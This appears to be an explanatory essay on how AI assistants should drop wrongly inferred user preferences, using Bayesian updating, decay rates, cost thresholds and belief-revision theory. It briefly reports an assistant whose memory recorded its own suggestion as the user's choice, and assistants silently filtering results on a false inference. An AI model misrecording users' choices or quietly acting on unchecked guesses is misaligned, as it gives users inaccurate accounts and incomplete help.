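# How AI assistants should give up goals they wrongly inferred about a user

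## Inferred goals and the reasons to give one up

Requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude leave out most of what the user wants. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lisbon seldom mentions a price range or a dislike of stairs, so the assistant guesses such preferences from earlier requests, choices and passing remarks. Researchers call this personalization or user modelling. Some guesses are wrong from the start, and others become wrong as people change. If the assistant keeps acting on them, it gives poor help, and the user may not know why.

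Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian recipes because a guest is coming to dinner on Saturday. The assistant supplies the recipes and also concludes that the user is vegetarian. Months later, the user asks for somewhere to eat near the office, and the assistant leaves every steakhouse off the list without saying so. The recipe request was some evidence that the user was vegetarian, since vegetarians ask for such recipes more often than other people do, but the assistant overlooked that the food was for a guest.

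The user's supposed vegetarianism is an *inferred goal*, something the assistant concludes the user wants or prefers although the user has not said so. "Goal" here covers lasting tastes as well as aims for a single evening, and "inference" is short for "inferred goal". A *stated preference* is one the user has expressed outright. In practice, the boundary between the two is not always clear. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) distinguishes explicit, incidental and inferential ways of expressing a preference, refining Rich's 1979 distinction between explicit and implicit, and notes that most users do not state their preferences to chatbots. An assistant can also turn a stated preference into an inference by reading too much into it, for instance by taking "no meat this week, please" to mean that the user is vegetarian.

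To *retire* an inference is to stop acting on it and on anything the assistant concluded from it. Suppose an assistant wrongly inferred that a user doesn't eat meat. It can keep the old note, marked as wrong, and still have retired the inference if steakhouses are back among its suggestions. Deleting the note isn't enough if the assistant has also recorded that the user "likes meat-free restaurants" and keeps filtering on that basis.

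### Four situations

What the assistant should do about the user's diet depends on what is wrong with its belief.

The user may never have been vegetarian. The assistant should drop a *false inference* of this kind entirely, and the answers that relied on it were already wrong when the assistant gave them. The dinner request still supports a different belief, that this guest does not eat meat. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that handles a very similar case. The system records each belief about a user with its evidence, its scope (the situations in which it applies) and its status. In the paper's illustration, the system keeps a partner's vegetarian preference on record but does not apply it when the user orders dinner.

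Some false inferences have no basis in the user's conduct. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors over editions read by celebrities. Its memory then recorded the suggestion as the user's own preference and listed a title as the user's choice, though the user had not chosen one.

If the user was instead vegetarian in March but started eating meat in July, the belief is an *outdated inference*. The assistant's spring answers were right when it gave them, and the old belief is still useful as history, for example when the user asks in December for that curry from the spring. Lu and colleagues therefore mark such a belief as superseded instead of overwriting it. They argue that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has merely withdrawn.

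A goal can also end because somebody has achieved it. The wish for three recipes ends once the dinner has taken place, even though nobody was mistaken or changed their mind. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. As *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) restates it, the agent believes that the goal does not yet hold, and keeps the goal until it believes either that it has come true or that it never will. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that drops a goal only on those two grounds "fanatically committed". They contrast it with an agent whose commitment is relativized, which may also drop a goal when some specified condition holds.

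An assistant needs relativized goals because it works towards somebody else's ends. If the guest cancels on Friday, a fanatical assistant would keep drawing up the shopping list, because the dinner has not been cooked and is still possible to cook. The obvious condition to attach to a goal is that the user still wants it. A wrongly inferred goal fails that condition from the start. Cohen and Levesque's 1990 theory gives little help here. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* observes that they leave room for "other reasons" to abandon a goal but do not analyse them.

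Robots have the same difficulty with errands. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), a set of lessons from work on human-robot interaction, mentions a request to bring a bottle to Bob, which the robot can postpone until it has located him. Finding Bob makes the errand possible, but it doesn't show that anyone still wants the bottle brought to him. The paper proposes keeping a small record for each task of the events that would complete it, cancel it, make it expire or call for clarification. People also repeat intended actions that are no longer relevant, which psychologists call "commission errors". *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the example of buying bread twice.

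Finally, a belief about a user can be true and current but still be a bad guide to the request at hand. A lifelong vegetarian booking a father's birthday dinner may need a steakhouse. The assistant should set the preference aside for that request and keep it for the next. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this distinction between whether a preference is true and whether it applies. It keeps a preference and a request fixed and varies the circumstances, such as who the recommendation is for, the occasion, or the money and time available. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with a wristband that holds only enough credit for the self-serve urn, so the preference is unchanged but can't determine what the user buys.

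*Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between stable preferences, which hold in any context, and situational ones, which depend on context. The distinction matters both when an assistant answers and when it decides what to remember. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, contrasts "I usually spend forty dollars", a fact worth keeping, with "Only sixty tonight", a condition on one task. An assistant that saved the sixty-dollar figure would make the same mistake as the one that saved the guest's diet.

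### Evidence against an inference

Different kinds of evidence could show an assistant that the user is not, or is no longer, vegetarian, and they vary greatly in strength. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, offers a way to compare them.

The plainest reason to give up an inferred goal is an *explicit correction*, in which the user says that a belief about them is wrong or has changed, as in "I'm not vegetarian, that was for a guest." A bare "I eat meat" leaves unclear whether the belief was always false or has gone out of date, and therefore what to make of older conclusions that rested on it. Users also ask assistants to stop using something that is true, perhaps because they are tired of hearing about it. Lu, Guo and their co-authors give such a belief the status "retracted", which restricts its use without declaring it false. The larger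 limitation is that users have to notice an error before they can correct it, and it is hard to notice that a restaurant is missing from a list.

A *contrary choice* is weaker evidence. The user books a table at a steakhouse, but the steak may be for a client, just as the recipes were for a guest. Lu and colleagues illustrate the general point with a gift, since what someone picks for a friend reveals little about their own taste. Several such bookings on unrelated occasions would be stronger evidence than one. The filter also limits the choices the user can make. Someone who sees only vegetarian restaurants will pick a vegetarian restaurant, and an assistant that counts each pick as new support will become more confident in a belief that its own filter has kept the user from contradicting.

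An *implied change* occurs when the user says something that implies an earlier belief no longer holds, without saying so directly. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for this case. The new remark, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, must make the earlier belief untenable, and no remark since the one that supported that belief may have explicitly negated it or marked it as obsolete, with words such as "I no longer..." or "actually, I now...".

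They divide such conflicts by what the new remark is about. It may concern the same attribute as the old belief, as when a user who once lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. Or it may concern something else that affects the old belief indirectly. In their main example, a user who cycles to work every day asks, months later, how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The user has not mentioned cycling, but a plan for next week's commute should not include it. In the vegetarian case, "how long should I rest my Sunday roast beef?" would be about diet itself, while "my doctor has put me on a high-iron diet" would bear on whether the user is vegetarian only through a chain of reasoning, and a weak one, since lentils also contain iron.

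The broken leg also shows that the boundaries between the four situations are not sharp. Chao and colleagues treat the cycling belief as invalidated, and for the coming week it is. But an assistant that erased the belief would have to learn it again by summer, once the leg had healed, so it may be better to set the belief aside for a while and check later.

The *passing of time* is evidence against a belief even when nothing contradicts it. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) compares "I had a bagel for breakfast", which is useless the next day, with "I work as a teacher", which should stay relevant for years. In the paper's constructed data, long-lived facts remain valid for 90 days to ten years, and the most fleeting ones for one to ten days. The paper adds that the same type of fact may last for one user and pass quickly for another, so content alone doesn't determine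 how long a fact stays valid. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) assigns facts to categories that decay at different rates, so that a chronic illness outlasts a lunch order. It also ties some facts to events, so "Flight at 6am tomorrow" expires with the flight. By this reasoning, the assistant also misjudged time when it recorded a diet, because it treated a request about a guest's dinner, which concerned a few days, as if it would apply for years.

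An assistant should be more careful about giving up a goal because of the user's silence than because of the calendar. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) holds that memory should give an old signal less weight when later behaviour stops supporting it. That is sensible for a hobby the user used to mention every week. But a user who has not mentioned vegetarianism since spring may have given it up, or may not have talked about food.

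### Where an inference persists

An assistant can hold an inference in several places, and deleting it from one may not delete it from the others. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts AI systems' memory by where it is held: in separate units that people can inspect and edit, in the model's parameters, or in its internal hidden states. For a user who wants to remove a wrong inference, it helps to divide the editable units further, into the current conversation and the notes that remain after it ends.

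The simplest place for an inferred goal to persist is the text of the current conversation. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces each reply from the preceding text, or as much of it as fits. That text includes both the user's request for recipes and the assistant's own replies. Once the assistant has written "since you're vegetarian, you might like...", that phrase becomes part of the input for later replies, and the model can treat it as something the user and the assistant had agreed on.

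A *memory store* is a set of notes about a user that a product keeps between conversations and feeds back to the model. Through these notes, a conversation about dinner in spring can affect one about lunch in autumn. People can read, correct or delete a note if they know it exists. Deleting it does not remove it from a conversation where the model has already received it. If a user corrects the model in conversation, the correction won't carry over to later conversations unless it also reaches the store.

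The third place is the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which may encode a picture of the person writing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) contrasts older dialogue systems, which extracted facts about the user and stored them in an external memory, with current models, which infer traits from cues unprompted and hold them in internal representations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this picture shows who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. A user cannot view the picture or delete part of it, as they could with a saved note. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can alter it, and both of these teams did so.

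Researchers still disagree about how much of a user model, or internal picture of the user, a language model has. Some have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a user's age or education from the model's internal activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that the accuracy of one well-known set of probes cannot establish that the model has a user model, because the wording of the conversations already reveals those attributes. This argument does not show that the model lacks one.

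Hidden states like these arise while the model processes a conversation, so the same text or stored note can produce the same picture of the user again. Beliefs stored in the model's parameters are harder to change. If a developer trains the model on a user's history, the belief becomes part of its weights, and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh point out that weights, unlike an external store, have no direct operations for adding, updating and deleting information.

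### Two errors

An assistant can keep an inference too long or drop one that is still true. The second error is called *over-retirement*, and it includes dropping preferences the user has stated. For example, a vegetarian user might order a lamb dish for a visiting brother. If the assistant treats the order as proof that the user now eats meat and suggests lamb the next day, it has discarded a correct belief because of one misleading choice.

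Keeping a wrongly inferred goal does more harm than the occasional missed restaurant. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) considers notes such as "keep it brief", which an assistant saves once and then applies to questions the user did not have in mind. A short answer to a medical or legal question may leave out the one warning that mattered, and the user has no way of telling what is missing.

Making an assistant drop wrong beliefs faster usually makes it drop right ones faster too. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe the problem as one of decay. If a system uses a single rate for everything, it either loses stable facts too early or keeps temporary ones indefinitely. Similarly, *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* warns that a robot with a timeout on every task may forget an obligation that still matters. *DynamicMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, scores retention and updating separately because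 a mechanism that protects a stable fact can also block its replacement.

*Jarvis* takes a sensible precaution against one error but leaves room for the other. It adds a fact to the user's profile only when the user explicitly states something lasting or asks the assistant to remember it, and it replaces a saved record only when the user explicitly corrects it. These rules would have kept the guest's diet out of the profile, and they would keep a single order of lamb from replacing a true record. But a user who once said "I'm vegetarian" and now asks about resting the Sunday roast has not explicitly corrected the old record, so it stays.

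An assistant can sometimes reduce the risk of keeping a wrong belief without making it more likely to lose a correct one. It can record the scope of what it infers. The note "Saturday's guest does not eat meat" would have been enough to plan the dinner and would not have affected the restaurant list. It can also set a belief aside for a single request, since it can easily return to it later. Where neither is enough, the assistant has to weigh the harm of keeping a wrong belief against the harm of dropping a correct one, and both depend on the subject. Keeping a vegetarian filter too long spoils a few lunches, whereas dropping a nut allergy that the user still has could put them in hospital.

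## How much contrary evidence should end an inference

To compare the harm of keeping a wrong belief with the harm of dropping a right one, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely the belief is to be true. Bayes' rule gives the change in that estimate after each observation. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

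odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the inference is true, divided by its probability if the inference is false. A ratio above 1 supports the inference, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are vegetarian, and 95% of vegetarians' recipe requests are for meatless dishes, compared with 30% of everyone else's. (These numbers, like the others in the vegetarian example, are only illustrative.) The odds that a new user is vegetarian are 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and one request for a meatless recipe has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If a user makes three such requests on unrelated occasions, the assistant multiplies the odds by that ratio three times and gets about 1.67, which is a probability of 63%.

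### Three requests for one dinner

In the example, however, the user asked for all three recipes because of one guest. Multiplying the three ratios assumes that a meat-eater would make three meatless requests only 2.7% of the time (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30), but a meat-eater planning a starter, a main course and a dessert for a vegetarian guest will make all three. Because the requests have a common cause, the assistant should count them as one observation, which raises the probability that the user doesn't eat meat from 5% to only 14%. If the user mentioned the guest, the probability should hardly rise at all. An assistant that treats the three requests as independent will think the false inference is more likely than not, when the odds are six to one against it.

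Pieces of evidence can also be partly dependent on each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that relied on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence than two copies of one paper. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for partly dependent evidence. If the errors of k observations are normally distributed with equal variance and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the observations are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three observations are worth one and a half independent ones. Applied loosely to the recipes, the formula would put the chance that the user is vegetarian at about 23%.

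Counting each source only once can therefore discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave four language models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how far reports from the same source shared their errors, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost perfectly followed an instruction to count each source once, and their answers got worse. The added error almost exactly matched the error built into the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly correct. The instruction also worsened the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers in that condition, but improved them when the reports were copies.

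The way a memory store divides up its notes may matter too. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting one source into four records raised the models' support for that source's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four sources into one record lowered support for their answer by 9 to 32 points. The texts were arguments and web pages rather than notes about users, but a store that keeps separate notes about the starter, the main course and the dessert makes the same kind of split.

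An assistant can also mistake its own words for new evidence, for example when a summary repeats its remark "since you're vegetarian". *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models by giving them one observation and then eight reports that only passed it on, each quoting the model's latest estimate. After ordinary training on the task, the models' odds shifted by a factor of about three on average, roughly as much as one genuine recipe request shifts them in the vegetarian example. Additional training aimed at this mistake removed about nine-tenths of the shift. That training relied on *provenance*, a record of which remark or event each report came from. Without such a record, an assistant cannot reliably tell a repetition from a new observation.

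### Weak and strong contrary signs

The same calculation works for contrary evidence. Suppose the assistant is 63% confident that the user who made three unrelated requests is vegetarian, and the user then books a table at a steakhouse. Vegetarians sometimes do this for clients or relatives, so suppose they do it half as often as other people. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2, and the assistant's confidence falls to 46%. If the user instead asks how long to rest the Sunday roast beef, the ratio might be 1/25, since few vegetarians cook beef, and confidence would fall to 6%.

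Between four and five independent steakhouse bookings would lower the belief as much as the question about beef does. Several bookings for the same client would lower it less, because contrary evidence can also have a common cause. An assistant that counted each of those bookings separately could drop a true belief through the same mistake that led it to adopt a false one after the dinner.

### Beliefs that weaken with time

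These calculations assume that the user's diet stays the same. To allow for change, the assistant needs a *hazard rate*, h, the chance per month that the preference has changed. In the simplest model, a change wipes out what the assistant knew, and the chance that the user is vegetarian returns to the base rate, b, the share of vegetarians among users in general. Next month's belief is then (1 − h) times this month's belief plus h times b. After n months without evidence, it is:

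P(n) = b + (P(0) − b)(1 − h)^n

where P(0) is the belief at the start. If the assistant starts at 90%, with a base rate of 5% and a hazard rate of 10% a month, its belief falls to about 50% after six months and 29% after twelve, without any contrary evidence. Ten per cent a month suits a passing enthusiasm better than a diet. At 1% a month, the belief would still be 80% after a year and would take more than five years to reach 50%.

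Statisticians call this problem change-point detection, which means finding when the process behind a series of observations abruptly changes. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability for every possible length of time since the last change and updates them all with each new observation. Like the formula above, it assumes that the data after a change are independent of the data before it, so its predictions for each possible time of change use only the data since then. An assistant using this method that became sure its user's diet had changed in July would stop using recipe requests from the spring to infer the user's diet in the autumn.

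Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, combine the hazard rate with the odds calculation for a choice between two alternatives. Before adding each new observation, their rule moves the existing belief towards even odds, and moves it further when the hazard rate is higher. If there is a 10% chance of a switch between observations, the belief carried forward cannot exceed 90%, however much evidence supported it. Without this limit, a year of meatless orders could push the odds to thousands to one, and the question about roast beef would barely lower the belief. With the limit, that one question lowers it from 90% to 26%.

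The result depends on having roughly the right hazard rate. Glaze and colleagues found that people learn such rates imperfectly when judging which of two sources produced each data point in a series. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, a 2021 study, found that participants behaved as if the hazard rate were 0.115 when their own actions produced the observations, compared with 0.191 when they only watched. With the lower rate, they needed more contrary evidence to change their minds, which made them more accurate when the truth seldom changed and less accurate when it changed often. An assistant with too low a hazard rate would likewise be better at keeping true beliefs but slower to drop outdated ones.

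### When to use, ask or drop

A probability does not settle what the assistant should do, because the two errors may differ in cost. Suppose that acting on a false goal costs 10, ignoring a true one costs 2, and asking the user costs 1. Suppose also that the user's answer settles the matter. If p is the probability that the inference is true, the expected costs are:

- using the inference: 10 × (1 − p)
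- asking the user: 1
- dropping the inference: 2 × p

To minimize expected loss, the assistant should use the inference when p is above 0.9, drop it when p is below 0.5, and ask in between. If it had no way to ask, it should use the inference when p is above 0.83 and drop it when p is below, since the two options have equal expected loss at that point. Asking is never the best option if the loss from asking is more than about 1.7, because using or dropping the inference then has a lower expected loss at every value of p.

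The table uses the thresholds to show how much contrary evidence is enough to end the inference about each of three users. The first asked for three recipes for one dinner, the second asked for three on unrelated occasions, and the third said "I'm vegetarian", which the assistant treats as 99% certain.

| What the assistant knows | Belief now | After a steakhouse booking (ratio 1/2) | After the roast beef question (ratio 1/25) |
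|---|---|---|---|
| Three recipes, one dinner | 14%: drop | 8%: drop | under 1%: drop |
| Three unrelated requests | 63%: ask | 46%: drop | 6%: drop |
| "I'm vegetarian" | 99%: use | 98%: use | 80%: ask |

The assistant needs no contrary evidence to drop the belief based on one dinner, since it should never have acted on it. One weak contrary sign is enough to end the belief based on three unrelated requests. The belief based on the user's own statement survives the steakhouse booking, which is the right result if the meal was for a client, and the question about beef gives the assistant a reason to check. Under this calculation, the assistant doesn't need extra evidence to drop a belief just because it has already been using it.

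In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that helped users of Microsoft Outlook schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the text of an open email how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the greatest expected value. The thresholds could change with the situation. The program should be surer before it acts when the user is absorbed in something else, because unwanted help is then more disruptive, but it can act on less evidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Users could also set the thresholds themselves or specify how bad each kind of mistake would be.

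The same reasoning applies to other decisions about food. If the assistant is about to pay a caterer for forty vegetarian meals, the harm from acting on a false goal might be 100, and the threshold for using the belief rises to 99%. If it is only listing vegetarian restaurants above steakhouses, the harm might be 1. Asking is then not worthwhile, and the assistant should use the belief whenever it is above one-third. A belief of 63% is therefore enough to reorder a list but not to remove restaurants from it without asking. Horvitz similarly recommends doing less when a program is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week.

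Both thresholds are lower for a nut allergy. Suppose ignoring a real allergy does 1,000 units of harm and avoiding nuts unnecessarily does 2. The assistant should then avoid nuts without asking whenever the allergy is more likely than not, and stop checking only when the probability is below 0.1%. It therefore needs much stronger contrary evidence to drop an inferred allergy than to drop an inferred diet.

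The calculation covers only one request, so it often understates how useful asking is. If the assistant expects to recommend restaurants ten times, the penalty for a wrong belief rises to 100 and the penalty for missing a real preference to 20, while the penalty for asking once is still 1. It should ask at any probability between 5% and 99%. This is a strong reason to check an inference before saving it for later conversations, at least if the preference is likely to last that long.

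### Where the likelihoods come from

In practice, the assistant has to estimate the likelihood ratio, and the result is sensitive to that estimate. If meat-eaters' recipe requests were meatless 60% of the time instead of 30%, three unrelated requests would raise the belief to only 17%.

A language model can estimate the likelihoods itself. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps five written hypotheses about what a user wants, such as a preference for concise technical details. When the user chooses one of several replies, a model scores the replies as if each hypothesis in turn were true, and a formula turns the scores into a probability for the user's choice under that hypothesis. Hypotheses that made the choice more probable gain weight. The system skips greetings, typos and other turns that contain no useful evidence, which amounts to giving them a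 likelihood ratio of 1.

After 20 turns, profiles built this way correctly predicted real users' choice of reply 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best competing method. For simulated users in a second dataset, the figures were 38% and 30%. The model's estimates therefore contain useful information, but better predictions do not show that a hypothesis with a weight of 90% is true nine times out of ten. The thresholds for using a hypothesis, asking the user about it or dropping it need that kind of accuracy. The weights also always add up to one, so a wrong hypothesis can look well supported if the user's real goal is not among the five.

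Lu and colleagues describe a Bayesian update for their memory system that includes a term for changing preferences. The system does not calculate probabilities. They use the update only to guide its design, because exact inference over natural-language conversations is intractable.

Earlier language models also had trouble updating their beliefs. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on recommending flights to users whose preferences they had to infer. The recommendations did not improve as evidence accumulated. Researchers have since trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian's answers, a method called Bayesian teaching. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, updated its beliefs by about the right amount in the early rounds of repeated games but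 by too little in later rounds. An assistant with the same weakness would be slowest to respond to corrections made late in a long conversation.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered almost perfectly, which suggests that the strongest recent models can do this arithmetic when someone supplies the numbers. The prompt stated how reliable each report was and which reports shared a source. An assistant inferring a user's goal has to estimate both itself, and the dinner example shows how much the answer depends on which reports share a source.

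### Choices and silences the assistant has shaped

The likelihood of a choice depends on the options the user saw. Suppose vegetarians are three times as likely as other people to pick a meat-free restaurant from a full list. If the assistant has already filtered the list to meat-free restaurants, any choice will be meat-free, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An assistant that still used a ratio of 3 would raise its confidence that the user is vegetarian from 63% to 94% after two such choices, which is past the threshold for using the belief without asking. HyperTrace avoids this error in principle, because it calculates the probability of a choice from the replies the user was actually offered.

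Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant says "since you're vegetarian" and the user carries on. A vegetarian has no reason to object, but other people may also let the remark pass if it doesn't affect what they asked for. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) provides some evidence of how often this happens. The study simulated up to 80 sessions between assistants with memory and users played by Claude Sonnet 5, who had assigned attributes such as occupation and household size. When an assistant brought up a wrong value for one of these attributes from an earlier session, the simulated users corrected it 31% of the time. In 68% of cases they neither corrected it nor declined to discuss it.

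If an assistant treats everything short of an objection as agreement, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5, on these figures. That would raise a belief from 63% to 71%. Silence alone is weaker evidence, because this ratio also counts explicit confirmations, which are stronger. Across all the assistants' mentions of personal attributes, most of them correct, 66% of users' reactions contained no confirmation, correction or refusal. The 68% and 66% have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but silence seems to have been about as common after wrong statements as after right ones, which would put its likelihood ratio close to 1.

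Repeated silence adds little more evidence, because someone who ignores the remark once as unimportant will probably ignore it again. An assistant that counted five silences as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise its confidence from 63% to about 92% and stop asking. In the simulations, 65% of the wrong values that users let pass went into the assistant's memory. When the model next inferred the user's attributes from its records, it repeated 46% of them. The users were simulated, and the errors concerned personal facts rather than goals. In a pilot with eight people, however, participants also left most of the assistant's mentions uncorrected, but they had been told not to state their attributes.

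*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) compares this kind of loop with the one in social media feeds, which rank content by predicted engagement and then learn from users' reactions to it. An assistant can build a loop around a user's goals and circumstances, and the user may not be able to see the stored profile behind its advice. To get informative evidence again, the assistant has to loosen the filter or ask the user. If it puts a few steakhouses back on the list, the user's next choice can count for or against the belief.

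### The limits of expiry dates

A simpler way to handle change is to give each inference an expiry date. This assumes that the preference certainly holds until that day and that the inference is worthless as evidence afterwards. It works for a goal with a known end, such as planning Saturday's dinner. Most preferences could change at any time, and the chance of change may vary. Adams and MacKay show that this chance, called the hazard rate, is constant only if the intervals between changes are "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last change doesn't affect when the next will come. Diets probably aren't memoryless, since someone who has been vegetarian for ten years seems less likely to stop next month than someone who started in January.

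A single date also ignores how strong the belief was initially. With a hazard rate of 10% a month and the original costs, a belief of 63% falls below the threshold for dropping it in less than two and a half months, while a belief of 99% takes about seven. After about a month, the stronger belief also falls into the range for asking, so the assistant would need one date for checking with the user and a later one for dropping the belief.

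Gradual forgetting at a fixed rate comes closer, and some memory systems use it. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) tracks preferences such as tone and reply length by combining the average of the most recent turns with a longer-running average that gives older turns steadily less weight. A large gap between the two averages is a sign that the preference may have changed. Glaze and colleagues' analysis suggests that forgetting at a fixed rate approximates the ideal rule well when each observation is weak, but that accumulating evidence without forgetting, up to a ceiling, works better when observations are strong. Sun and colleagues' averages also count turns rather than days, so twenty messages in one evening reduce an old preference's weight as much as twenty messages spread over a year.

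Some beliefs should have no expiry date. In the formula for change over time, a belief's probability never falls below the base rate. If one user in a hundred has a nut allergy, time alone can't bring the probability below 1%, and the assistant could stop checking only at 0.1%.

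## Withdrawing an inference and everything built on it

Once an assistant has enough evidence to stop believing that a user is vegetarian, it still has to decide what else to change. It may have inferred from that belief that the user avoids steakhouses and prefers shoes made without leather. Philosophers and computer scientists call the study of this problem belief revision. Most of their theory uses no probabilities, since an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, but it does cover the logical connections between beliefs, which the odds for a single belief don't capture.

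### Adding, giving up and revising

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a set, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. No real reasoner believes all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took K to be what the agent is committed to believing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006).

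AGM has three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To accept that the user eats meat, the assistant first gives up "the user does not eat meat" and then adds "the user eats meat". If it skipped the first step, it would hold a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

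Contraction usually has more than one possible result. Suppose the assistant believes that the user is vegetarian and that vegetarians don't want steakhouses, and has to give up the conclusion that this user doesn't want them. Logically, it could drop either premise. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and first giving up those with the least explanatory power and informational value, which usually means keeping general laws over single facts. Here the assistant would keep the rule about vegetarians and drop the claim about the user, which is the right result.

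However, when an assistant decides which beliefs about a user to keep, it should rank them by how well the evidence supports them, not by how much they explain. "The user is vegetarian" would explain the recipes, the restaurant choices and the shoes, so it would rank high by explanatory power even if the only evidence for it was one dinner. Ranking by evidence would usually put stated preferences above inferences.

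### When new information should not win

Under AGM revision's *success postulate*, the agent always believes the new sentence after revising. This suits most explicit corrections but not weak evidence. If the assistant interprets a steakhouse booking as "the user eats meat", it has to accept that sentence and give up the user's statement, "I'm vegetarian". In the earlier calculation, the booking lowered the probability that the user is vegetarian only from 99% to 98%.

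Part of the mistake occurs before the theory applies, when the assistant takes the risky step of inferring the user's diet from a restaurant booking. "The user booked a table at a steakhouse" is consistent with the user being vegetarian, so the assistant can accept it without giving anything up.

*Non-prioritized revision* can reject new information in favor of old beliefs. One form, semi-revision, adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the beliefs it contradicts. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced the operation for restoring consistency in 1991. With semi-revision, the assistant could reject "the user eats meat" after comparing it with the user's own statement.

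In another version, Makinson's "screened revision", a core of beliefs is immune to change. A nut allergy seems worth protecting this way, since the assistant shouldn't stop believing in it after a few orders of almond croissants, but the assistant would also have to reject the user's own statement that the allergy has gone. "Credibility-limited revision" instead specifies which inputs the agent will accept, so the assistant could accept what users say about their allergies and reject what it has guessed from their orders.

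If an assistant rejects each weak sign separately, though, ten steakhouse bookings on unrelated occasions will have no more effect than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called "improvement" that would help. It makes a sentence more plausible without yet making it a belief, so the agent may accept it after further evidence. The odds calculation does something similar with numbers.

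### Beliefs that come back

An agent that gives up a belief should not lose more than it has to. AGM expresses this with the *recovery postulate*:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

If the agent gives up a belief p and later adds it again, all its original beliefs return. That seems right for someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it.

The standard objection to recovery uses an example about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

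The same thing could happen with a user's diet. Suppose the assistant wrongly infers that a user is vegan, and from this that the user avoids milk. The user then mentions drinking milk every day, so the assistant gives up the belief that the user avoids milk and must also give up the belief that the user is vegan. A year later, the user develops a milk allergy and starts avoiding milk. Under recovery, learning this would make the assistant believe again that the user is vegan.

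This happens because K contains every logical consequence of the assistant's beliefs. While the assistant believed the user was vegan, K also contained "if this user avoids milk, this user is vegan", because in classical logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its second part is. Under recovery, that sentence stays in K after the contraction, so when the assistant learns that the user avoids milk, it concludes again that the user is vegan.

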